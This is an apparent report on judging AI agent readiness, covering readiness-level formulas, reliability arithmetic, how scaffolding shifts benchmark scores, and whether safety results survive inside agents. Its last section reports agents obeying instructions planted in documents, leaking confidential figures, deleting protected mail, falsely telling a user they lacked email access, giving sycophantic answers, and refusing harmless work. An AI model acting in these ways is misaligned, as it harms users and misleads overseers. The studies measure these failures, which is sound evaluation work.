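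Ross (2016) addresses Kujawski's complaint in *Application of System and Integration Readiness Levels*, a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Ross requires that an SRL never exceed the TRL, so that a mature component cannot hide an immature one. Ross's formula multiplies a component's TRL by two ratios, one for the average level of its links and one for how ready it is to manufacture. Each ratio compares the actual level with the level a project should have reached at its current stage. A component whose links are behind schedule therefore scores below its TRL.

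Ross's own example breaks the requirement. In an imaginary laser weapon, the cooling and electrical systems each have a TRL of 3 but score 3.29 and 3.43 because their links are ahead of schedule. Capping the ratios at 1 would fix this, but Ross suggests it only as a further safeguard. The last step is still an average, so the weapon as a whole scores 2.19 even though its battle management component scores 0.86. Ross acknowledges that any single number for a complex system loses information and may mislead.

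Kujawski proposes two alternatives that need almost no mathematics. One is a table of how many parts and links are at each level. For the three-part example, it would show two parts at level 6 and one at 9, with one link at level 1 and another at 7. The other alternative is to report the lowest TRL and the lowest IRL, which here are (6, 1). Anyone who sees the 1 will ask about the link between parts 1 and 2, but no one could identify that problem from an SRL of 0.52. Kujawski admits that neither method estimates the cost or delay of going ahead, and would rather have engineers analyse those risks quantitatively.

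Practitioners at the 2024 workshop were also wary of formulas. Steven Hirshorn, a chief engineer at NASA, had counted 41 readiness and maturity scales in use and considered an equation for combining them neither practical nor useful. Jane Pinelis of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory thought a single equation for all missions could be dangerous, because the importance of each input varies from mission to mission.

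Opinions on IRLs themselves were more mixed. Kory Matthews, a retired Boeing vice president, said IRLs had helped the company find and solve problems at a product's key interfaces early in development. Scott Fisher, who had led integration for the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, said generic IRLs did not help with AI at all and that AI would need versions for particular kinds of work. The Army did not formally use IRLs. Rating connections seems worthwhile when it makes a team test them sooner, but the case for putting the ratings into a formula is weak.

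### The lowest level is a ceiling

NASA's rule that a system takes the level of its lowest-rated element avoids the problem with ordinal scales. A minimum depends only on order, so relabelling the levels cannot change which of two systems ranks higher. The rule also prevents a strong part from making up for a weak one. The heritage rule would lower the office assistant's model from 9 to 5. This would cut the assistant's SRL with perfect links from 0.56 to 0.41, but its lowest level would remain at 3.

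The lowest level among the parts is only an upper limit, however, because NASA rates a unit lower still if its elements have never run together. Experienced engineers judge together how much lower, based on how complex the integration is. Three level 9 components that have never worked together therefore make a system below level 9, and its level can't be calculated from theirs. Sauser and colleagues similarly say, in their description of IRL 8, that some defects remain hidden until engineers observe two technologies interacting in the real system.

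Sauser and colleagues object that a minimum ignores the technologies ahead of the rest. This matters to a manager who wants to move staff from advanced parts to struggling ones, but much less to someone deciding whether to deploy, because an advanced part does not make a defective one safer. Popovich considers both the minimum and the average too simple, and describes a software tool that reports both, along with a list of the parts at the lowest level. NASA separately assesses how hard each technology will be to advance, since a system with one part at level 3 needs less work than a system with ten such parts.

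The rule also ignores what each part does. An experimental feature that picks colours for calendar entries would hold the whole assistant at level 3, even if nobody needs the feature. The company could rate only the parts the intended use depends on, but it would have to choose them carefully, because even the colour feature matters if it can crash the calendar or insert text into the model's prompt.

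A less obvious weakness of the minimum is that it assumes a 4 for one kind of part represents roughly as much evidence as a 4 for another. At the 2024 workshop, Captain Xavier Lugo, who commanded a task force in the Defense Department's AI office, said that "an 8 in hardware doesn't mean the same in AI". If a model's 5 represents less evidence than a memory store's 4, the lowest number may not belong to the least mature part. Kujawski's pair of minima partly avoids this problem because assessors don't have to compare parts with connections, but they still have to compare models with ordinary software.

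### What measured reliabilities can do

Measured failure rates do allow arithmetic. A part that fails in 2% of steps fails twice as often as one that fails in 1%, and relabelling cannot change that. Ross's version of the IRL scale requires such measurements at level 9, where engineers must have fully characterised an interface's failure rate.

Suppose the assistant's developers have measured how often each part does its job at one step of a task. The figures here are invented: 0.99 for the model, 0.995 for the tools and 0.97 for the memory store. If failures are independent and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 20 steps is

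$$(0.99 \times 0.995 \times 0.97)^{20} \approx 0.40$$

This result also shows the developers which part to improve. If they switch to a model that works 99.9% of the time, the assistant completes 48% of its tasks. If they raise the memory store's reliability to 99%, it completes 61%. Even with a perfect model, it would complete only 49%, because the memory store would still fail. A list of TRLs shows that the memory store is less mature than the model, but not how many tasks will fail because of it.

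The calculation depends heavily on errors being independent, which they are not when they share a cause. Suppose the memory store gets everything right for 97% of employees and everything wrong for the other 3%, perhaps because it confuses people with the same surname. On average it still works in 97% of steps. But for most employees its failures no longer accumulate over the 20 steps, so the assistant completes about 72% of its tasks overall instead of 40%, although it never works for the other 3% of employees. The developers cannot tell which situation they are in if they know only the 0.97 figure.

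Shared causes do more harm when the model reviews its own steps. If the review caught nine out of ten mistakes, the model's error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, which is as good as switching to the better model. But if the model repeats its mistakes during the review, an engineer who assumed independence would report 99.9% reliability when the true figure is about 99%.

Recovering from errors raises the completion rate. If the assistant noticed and repaired half of its failed steps, it would complete 64% of its tasks, and if it repaired four-fifths, it would complete 84%. These repairs depend on the orchestration, so measuring the model, the tools or the memory store in isolation would not include them.

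However, an agent can repair only the failures it notices. A calendar service that times out usually returns an error message, but when the memory store returns another employee's preference, the step looks like a success. If the assistant repaired every failure of its model and tools but none of its memory store's, it would complete only 54% of its tasks. The assistant also can't undo some failures. If it sends Dana an invitation for the wrong day, it can send a correction, but Dana may already have moved another meeting.

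The individual figures may also change when the parts run together. The developers might have measured the model's 0.99 on short, tidy prompts, while in the assistant it reads long records full of old search results. If its reliability there is 0.95, the assistant completes 18% of its tasks instead of 40%, even though every original measurement was accurate. The same problem led NASA to treat the lowest level as a ceiling.

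Multiplying the parts' reliabilities at least gives the developers a prediction they can test. They could run the complete assistant on 100 realistic tasks of 20 steps each. If the assumptions hold, it should complete about 40 of them, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than ten. If it completes 18 or 70, they should trust that count over the calculation and read the runs to find which assumption was wrong.

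## How much does the scaffolding change what the same model can do?

When the company chooses a model for its office assistant, it will probably start with published scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Each score comes from a model running inside somebody's scaffolding, and the company's own scaffolding will be different. Several groups have tested how much this matters by changing the scaffolding while keeping the model and the tasks the same. The scores differed by anywhere from nothing to more than 70 percentage points.

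### One model in Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Three tests compare its results in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffolding for programming, with its results in other scaffolding.

| Test | Opus 4.5 in other scaffolding | Opus 4.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific papers from their code) | 42% in CORE-Agent, 33% in a generalist scaffold | 78% |
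| SWE-bench Pro (changing real software) | 45.9% in a standard scaffold | 55.4% |
| METR's time horizon (length of task) | ReAct, a simple loop | No detectable difference |

The CORE-Bench figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton University. Its pages *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* give percentages that correspond to 35 of 45 tasks in Claude Code, 19 in CORE-Agent and 15 in the generalist scaffold. The whole benchmark cost $87 to run in Claude Code, $169 in CORE-Agent and $127 in the generalist scaffold. According to the leaderboard's page *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Code's advantage was especially large after the team corrected a few grading errors by hand.

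Zhang and colleagues report the SWE-bench Pro figures in their argument for disclosing the scaffolding. Scale Labs, which created the benchmark, tests models in a standard scaffold called SWE-Agent. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another there, and Opus 4.5 scored higher in Claude Code by about twice that much. But this was not a controlled experiment. Quesma (2026) marks the 55.4% as self-reported, so different organisations produced the two scores, and their tests may have differed in other ways. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because each score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points if both tests used all 731 public tasks.

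METR, a research organisation, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the agent completes about half the time. In February 2026 it compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a scaffold in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. A METR researcher resampled the results many times to see how much they depended on the particular tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is close to chance. With GPT-5, Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, beat METR's own Triframe scaffold in 14.5% of the resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

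### Comparisons across many models

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025 or earlier. On two of the benchmarks, the paper compares a specialised scaffold with a generalist one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, an older set of coding problems. Zhang and colleagues quote leaderboard results with large gaps, in which GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% in the generalist scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%.

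In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GAIA's questions require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace planned three attempts at each of 139 questions in three scaffolds. One was ReAct. Another had a planner to divide the task, an actor to do the work and a rater to review it. The third required the model to write a complete plan before using any tools.

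On the 86 harder questions, Opus 4.7 got 56% right in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude runs spoiled by a fault in Anthropic's web tool. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap from 28 points to 14, with a 95% interval of 6 to 22. The true gap may lie in between, because the fault affected runs that fetched web pages, and questions that require fetching pages may be harder than average. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points on the same questions. Opus 4.7 gained more on the harder questions than the two smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolding.

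*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by an unrelated group, analysed 52,168 runs, mostly of four Chinese models in four scaffolds, with four attempts at every task. MiniMax M3 solved 31% of 45 coding tasks in Codex and 63% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, while DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed between 31% and 36% in all four scaffolds. On ClawMark, a benchmark of workflows that last several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 out of 100 in OpenCode and 12 in Codex. Every Codex run ended normally and produced something to grade, so an operator who watched only for crashes would have thought the Codex version was better.

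Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller differences in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The same model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds. The largest difference, 46% against 38%, had a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, October 2026) is the best-controlled comparison of scaffolds so far. Liu and Han ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent. They also reran the same configurations unchanged, which most earlier studies had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Repeating a run also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

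For four of the models, Liu and Han also used most of the benchmark's other tasks. In eight of the 12 resulting pairwise comparisons of scaffolds, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points with 90% confidence. Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode. These results count against Zhang and colleagues' thesis that scaffolding often matters more than the choice among leading models, at least for coding tasks in well-developed scaffolds.

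### Why the sizes disagree

A new scaffold can look impressive because the old one was poor. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two versions of one coding scaffold. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In the plain version, the record of the task grew until it filled the window, and then the run stopped even if the work was unfinished. Once the window was half full, the improved version kept the newest four tool results whole and trimmed long older ones to their beginning and end. In one run, it cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

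| Context window (tokens) | Tasks solved, plain version | Tasks solved, improved version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 of 169 | 72 of 169 |
| 43,008 | 76 of 169 | 87 of 169 |
| 262,144 | 102 of 169 | 101 of 169 |

The advantage disappeared when the plain version had a large enough window. Shortening may not explain all of the gains in the smaller windows, because the improved version also interrupted the model when it kept repeating a failed command and prevented a few predictable command errors. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but three other open models also solved more tasks with the improved version in the smallest window. Lewis ran each task once per version and tested no large commercial models, so the exact gains may not carry over to them.

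The connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can matter just as much. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's generalist scaffold requires the model to write Python code for every action, which may be awkward for work on a large program. METR compared Claude Code with scaffolds it had already used for most of its measurements, which may be why Claude Code showed no improvement.

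Scaffolds also differ in the tools they offer and in what they tell the model. Starace's ReAct agents had a web browser but lacked the others' search tool and text editor, so the gap between ReAct and the other scaffolds combines the effects of planning and better tools. Opus 4.7 did about equally well in the two scaffolds that had identical tools. Kapoor and colleagues found a benchmark that told agents to return a blank if they could not find an answer, while the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models then returned an explanation and lost points.

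Internet access can distort a comparison even more. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could reach the web, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs they fetched the official fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off access. That would have left OpenCode without a working search tool, because it downloads its search program the first time it needs it, so they installed the program in advance.

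Scaffolds are harder to compare when their budgets differ. In the smallest window, Lewis's improved version took 6,517 steps and the plain version took 3,280, largely because the plain version kept stopping early. Some of the improved version's gain therefore comes from doing more work, though a buyer who can afford the extra work may not care. In Vats and Golev's study, two scaffolds had a limit of 40 turns, while OpenCode had only a time limit. METR quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to check whether it needed more, and the result barely changed.

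A model may also do better in the scaffolding its developer trained it with. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reports a controlled experiment in which training made a model prefer the actions that work best in its training scaffold. The model then did worse in a new scaffold without further training, even though better results were possible there than in the old one. After more training in the new scaffold, it became the best agent in the study. Liu and Han cite losses of up to 29 points when models trained on one scaffold's records moved to another. But the effect isn't always large. Opus 5.5's lead in Anthropic's own scaffold was only about 2 points and was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

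Finally, many of the studies are small. If an agent solves about half of 50 tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

This gives a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, but Liu and Han calculate that even a 13-point difference on 45 tasks would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a 5-point difference would be significant four times in five.

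Runs need to be repeated even when the sample is large, because a single run can suggest an effect of the scaffolding that the combined data don't support. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference, but it was no longer significant when they combined the runs.

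### Why there is no fixed scaffolding bonus

A buyer might hope to correct a published score by adding a few points for good scaffolding. This works only if a scaffold helps every model by the same amount. In general, the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ is

$$S_{mh} = \mu + a_m + b_h + c_{mh}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is how much better than average the model is, and $b_h$ is the same for the scaffold. The last term, $c_{mh}$, is the interaction, the effect specific to that pair. Treating the scaffold as a fixed bonus means assuming that the interaction is zero. The results for two models on the 45 coding tasks in *When Agents Fail* show how wrong this assumption can be.

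| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 36.1% | 30.6% |
| OpenCode | 32.2% | 62.8% |
| Change from Codex to OpenCode | −3.9 points | +32.2 points |

Based on DeepSeek's results alone, we would expect MiniMax to score about 27% in OpenCode, less than half its actual score. Which model scores higher also depends on the scaffold, with DeepSeek leading in Codex and MiniMax in OpenCode. MiniMax's strong performance in OpenCode does not carry over to other work. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long records, it scored 87% in Codex and 21% in OpenCode.

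Liu and Han also found interactions, though smaller ones. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is a small difference in how the scaffolds handle long answers. When the model's answer reached the maximum length, Claude Code asked it to continue and OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended this way, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points (90% interval 7 to 23) on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set of tasks.

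Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, looked for this pattern in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data, which covers 18 models. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the specialised scaffold helped every model. On GAIA, a specialised scaffold improved some models and harmed others. Two models picked at random had only a 58% chance of keeping the same relative ranking after the switch in scaffolds, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the comparisons use the leaderboard's generalist scaffold as the baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that another baseline could have produced quite different effects.

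Which scaffold works better can change between versions of one model. Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench Hard in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but the earlier Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse in Claude Code. *JoMoHa* (2026) reports a related experiment in a simulated household. The researchers alternated between improving a model and improving its scaffolding, then tested one saved scaffold with an earlier and a later version of the model. The scaffold interfered more with the later version. Removing it did not restore the earlier performance, so the model itself had also become worse at the task. A company that upgrades its assistant's model can't assume that scaffolding that helped the old model will still help.

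### Differences in cost

Vats and Golev found that two scaffolds running Qwen 3.6 Plus had almost the same success rate, but OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000.

The true ratio is probably smaller. By Vats and Golev's figures, Goose used about 750 tokens per turn, counting everything the model read and wrote. But even in mini-SWE-agent, which is deliberately minimal, the instructions and tool descriptions in each prompt take up about 800 tokens, so Goose's counter may have missed some of the text. They list differences in token accounting as one possible reason for the gap.

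Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's tokens and the developers' list prices. With Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per task than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Claude Code cost 4.28 yuan per solved task with GLM-5.3-Flash, compared with 1.36 yuan for OpenCode, with no detectable improvement.

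Token use depended on how much text the scaffold sent before the task began, how much of the record it kept, and how many steps the model took. The opening text is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 7,000 in OpenCode. A lighter scaffold doesn't always use fewer tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took an average of 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and it used the most tokens because its record kept growing.

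Larger cost differences are harder to attribute to scaffolding alone. Kapoor and colleagues report a ninefold difference in cost for a 2-point difference in accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark, but they compared GPT-5 in one scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 in another. Gundlach and colleagues report costs up to 100 times lower at the same accuracy, but they compared the best combinations of cost and accuracy in each scaffold, so the model may have changed too. The leaderboard's dollar figures also leave out the discounts that developers give for text a model has recently processed. Such text made up nearly all the input in Liu and Han's runs.

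Agents with the same success rate can also fail in ways that create different amounts of work for their users. In Vats and Golev's study, Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, while OpenHands was more likely to return a plausible but wrong solution. OpenCode more often ran out of time. Someone who has to check the results might prefer Goose even if it solved slightly fewer tasks.

### What a published score is worth to a buyer

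Suppose the office assistant's company finds two models with published scores of 80% and 76%, both in scaffolding unlike its own. The scores show that each model can do such tasks in at least one configuration. Either model could score much lower or higher in the company's assistant, since a change of scaffold halved MiniMax M3's coding score and raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78%. A 4-point lead therefore gives the company almost no reason to expect the first model to do better in its assistant. A 30-point lead would be much stronger evidence, because in the best-controlled study a new model changed twice as many outcomes as a new scaffold.

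The small differences that Liu and Han found are only partly reassuring. Claude Code and OpenCode are finished products whose developers have had time to remove the worst faults, but the assistant's memory store and orchestration are only weeks old. None of these experiments tested an in-house scaffold that new, though Lewis's plain version lost many tasks because of one simple design choice.

The tasks also differ from the assistant's work, since most of the studies test programming. VitaBench may be closer, because its 400 tasks involve conversations with users and requests to several services. On those tasks, the same model's success rate varied by 4 to 11 points across the four scaffolds in *When Agents Fail*. Most of the models are also no longer the latest. METR's two came out in 2025, and Starace's have newer successors. Liu and Han tested Opus 5.5, but none of the comparisons includes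 GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products to find out what the best agents can do. Comparing one kind of score with the other can mislead buyers. For November 2026, Morph's *swe bench pro* page gives 61.5% as the top SWE-bench Pro score in Scale's standard scaffold and 89.9% as the top score in a list of developers' own figures. The two scores belong to different models in different scaffolding, so the 28-point gap doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model or the scaffolding. Standard scaffolds also vary. The Center for AI Safety runs the same benchmark in one called Terminus-2, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

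A score is easier to use when the publisher describes the configuration. Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard lists each model with its scaffold, version, effort setting and cost. GPT-6 Astra in Codex fully solved 16.3% of the stages at the highest effort, for $3.87 each. At medium effort and in a later version of Codex, it fully solved 14.8%, for $1.33 each. These details let a buyer see what might account for the difference in cost.

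The company still needs to test the models in its own assistant. It could run both on 100 realistic requests, at least twice each, and then run the better one on the same requests in a plain ReAct loop with the same tools and permissions. A hundred requests are too few to reliably detect a 4-point difference between the models, but probably enough to reveal a 30-point loss. If the plain loop does clearly better, the company's new orchestration is lowering the model's performance, and a stronger model may not fix that.

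## Do a model's safety results still hold once it is inside an agent?

Before choosing a model for the office assistant, the company will probably look at its safety results. Developers usually get these by questioning the model without tools, a memory store or orchestration. If a change of scaffolding can halve a model's score on programming tasks, it might also change how safely the model behaves. Two large studies from 2026 tested this and seem to disagree. In one, most of the scaffolding made little difference to safety. In the other, most agents did almost nothing unsafe until researchers gave them full instructions. Once they had those instructions, they took harmful actions in 7% to 33% of safety test runs.

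### Questions and answers

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models, directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, were the versions available in February 2026. The questions came from four benchmarks, which test for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. A "safe" answer therefore means something different on each benchmark.

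The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the model's initial answer, and the model could then revise it. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split each question into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the results.

| | Safe answers | Change from direct use (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 75.9% | | |
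| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat any change under 2 points as negligible, and ReAct and the critic both met that standard. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions (1 ÷ 0.073). Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, but map-reduce still lowers the safety score by 5.6 points without Opus.

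The ReAct result is less reassuring than it looks. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and only about a quarter of the recorded runs contained a tool call. The scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, so in the other runs the model did little more than answer the question once with a slightly different prompt.

Map-reduce did worse largely because its sub-questions usually left out the answer options, and three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. Gringras recorded what the model received at each stage of 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options were visible in 75 of the original questions, but they appeared in none of the 150 first sub-questions, 3 of the 148 second ones and 5 of the 125 third ones. The final step received the whole question again, including the options, along with answers that the model had usually written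 without seeing those options. Suppose a question asks which of two people in a passage was forgetful, and one option is "cannot be determined". If a sub-question asks only who was forgetful, the model may answer with a name and then choose the option with that name in the final step.

Gringras tested this explanation by putting the options back into every sub-question, using 200 questions and five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none of it for Llama 4. The missing options therefore seem to explain much of the loss, but not all. The models' values may not have changed, but a company using this scaffold would still get the worse answers.

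Scaffolds with similar names can perform very differently because of small details in their implementation. On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lost 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular framework for making agents, lost only 4. This version included the original question with each sub-question.

The wording of the scaffolding's prompts can matter as much as its structure. In another experiment, Gringras compared three chains of four model calls that differed only in how sternly the prompts told the model to check its work. Mistral's accuracy on the bias questions fell from 89% with the mildest prompts to 67% with a stern warning about bias. When the passage did answer the question, the six models overall still answered "unknown" 9% of the time in direct use and 32% of the time with the stern warning. On the truthfulness questions, Llama 4's score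 rose from 79% with the mildest prompts to 88% with a stern warning about common misconceptions. The office assistant's engineers could easily write either kind of warning without thinking of it as a safety decision.

A higher score can also hide a drop in safety. On the refusal benchmark, map-reduce raised the average by 8.4 points, partly because models refused fewer harmless requests (GPT-5.2 went from refusing 57% of them to 37%). But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, falling from 94% to 83%. The benchmark has three harmless requests for every harmful one, so a model that refuses fewer of both can still score higher.

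### One score for safety

The averages also conceal large differences between models. The sycophancy results show this best, because map-reduce changed the overall average by only 0.4 points.

| Share of answers that resist the user's opinion | Direct use | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
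| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Nobody has fully explained why Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions. Llama 4 started so low that it had little room to get worse. The models' scores are also much closer together under map-reduce, perhaps because splitting up the question weakens the influence of each model's own habits. Gringras also found that when the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 75% of the time, compared with 60% otherwise. Opus repeated such details for half of the questions and Llama 4 for a quarter. This analysis was exploratory, so it can't show that the repetition caused the sycophancy.

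Comparing models by their average over all four benchmarks could mislead a company. When asked directly, Opus gives safe answers 85% of the time and Llama 4 does so 67% of the time. Under map-reduce, Opus falls to about 70% and Llama 4 rises to about 68%, so Opus's lead shrinks from 18 points to about 2.

Gringras also estimated how far anyone can rely on such an average. The measure is a generalisability coefficient, which in general has the form

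$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{models}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{models}}$ is the variation due to consistent differences between models, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variation due to the choice of tests and conditions. G would be close to 1 if the same models scored higher by the same margins on every test, and close to 0 if a different model scored highest each time.

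The estimate was 0.251, which would mean that only a quarter of the variation reflects lasting differences between models. But the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so a single safety score could be anything from useless to very good. Six models and four benchmarks are too few to establish which. A company that approved every model above 80% would therefore be relying on a score of unknown reliability.

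Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in results and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The scaffold figure can mislead because it reflects each scaffold's average effect across models. Opus's loss and Llama 4's gain nearly cancel out, though either would matter to a company that had chosen that model.

### Safe because unable

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work much like the office assistant's. It has 44 tasks set in working imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. Twenty are ordinary jobs, and the other 24 are safety tasks in which a careless agent might forward confidential figures to an outsider, delete protected mail, or obey instructions planted in a document. After each run, a program compares the services' databases with their earlier state, so the score depends on what the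 agent changed rather than what it said. The study covers 7,224 runs of six models in four scaffolds.

Safety runs score between −1 and 1. An agent that does something harmful scores below zero, one that does nothing scores zero, and one that finishes the job without harm scores up to 1. The unsafe action rate is the share of safety runs that score below zero, and the safe completion rate is the share that score at least 0.8.

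All six models ran in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for personal assistants. At first they had the tools but no added instructions, and they completed 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues then gave them guides to each service's commands and a page of general rules.

| With guides and rules, in OpenClaw | Task success | Unsafe action rate | Safe completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
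| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |
| *All six without them* | 0–8% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The bare agents look far safer in the middle column only because they could do almost nothing. Across all four scaffolds, between 39% and 65% of runs without the instructions ended within three steps. One agent had tools for reading email but didn't find them, and told its user that it had no access to email. Li and colleagues call such agents "safe because unable". They call an agent with an unsafe action rate of 10% and a safe completion rate of 48% "safe because careful". Only the safe completion rate distinguishes the two kinds of agent.

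Even among the working agents, a low unsafe action rate can have an incidental cause. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate in OpenClaw, but it refused to work in 39 runs after reading a notice that authentication was switched off in the simulated services. In Codex, it saw the same notice and kept working. If the company's assistant avoided harm for a similar reason, it could start causing harm after a change to one line of text.

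Li and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke violations, so Opus's 23% does not predict its rate in ordinary office work. The ranking of the models is also uncertain. The 95% interval is 8% to 40% for Opus's 23% and 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4's 7%, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Across the 33 combinations of model, scaffold and instructions, agents' success rate was 23 percentage points lower on tasks that involved several services than on tasks that involved one, and their unsafe action rate was 10 points higher. This result is relevant to an assistant that handles both mail and calendars, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks with several services may simply have been harder.

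### Tool knowledge and safety rules

The guides and the rules had different effects. The guides explain which commands exist and how to write them. Without the guides, agents invented commands and produced over a thousand errors. An agent that knows how to share a folder can do jobs that require it, but it can also share the wrong folder. In the six pairings of model and scaffold that Li and colleagues tested with the guides alone, the unsafe action rate rose from 0–4% to 9–48%.

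The table shows the results of adding the rules. The last column gives the share of runs that ended in harm, out of those that ended in either harm or safe completion. It is calculated from the study's rounded figures.

| | Unsafe action rate | Safe completion rate | Harm as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI | 48% → 33% | 20% → 23% | 71% → 59% |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 21% → 13% | 34% → 50% | 38% → 21% |
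| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 18% → 10% | 45% → 48% | 29% → 17% |
| GLM-5 in OpenClaw | 29% → 23% | 41% → 48% | 41% → 32% |
| Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw | 9% → 13% | 33% → 48% | 21% → 21% |
| Flash-Lite in OpenClaw | 18% → 23% | 8% → 26% | 69% → 47% |

The rules lowered the unsafe action rate in four of the six pairings and raised it in two. The increases look less worrying alongside the other measures. Flash-Lite in OpenClaw did more harm with the rules, but it also finished three times as many safety tasks properly, so harm made up a smaller share of what it accomplished.

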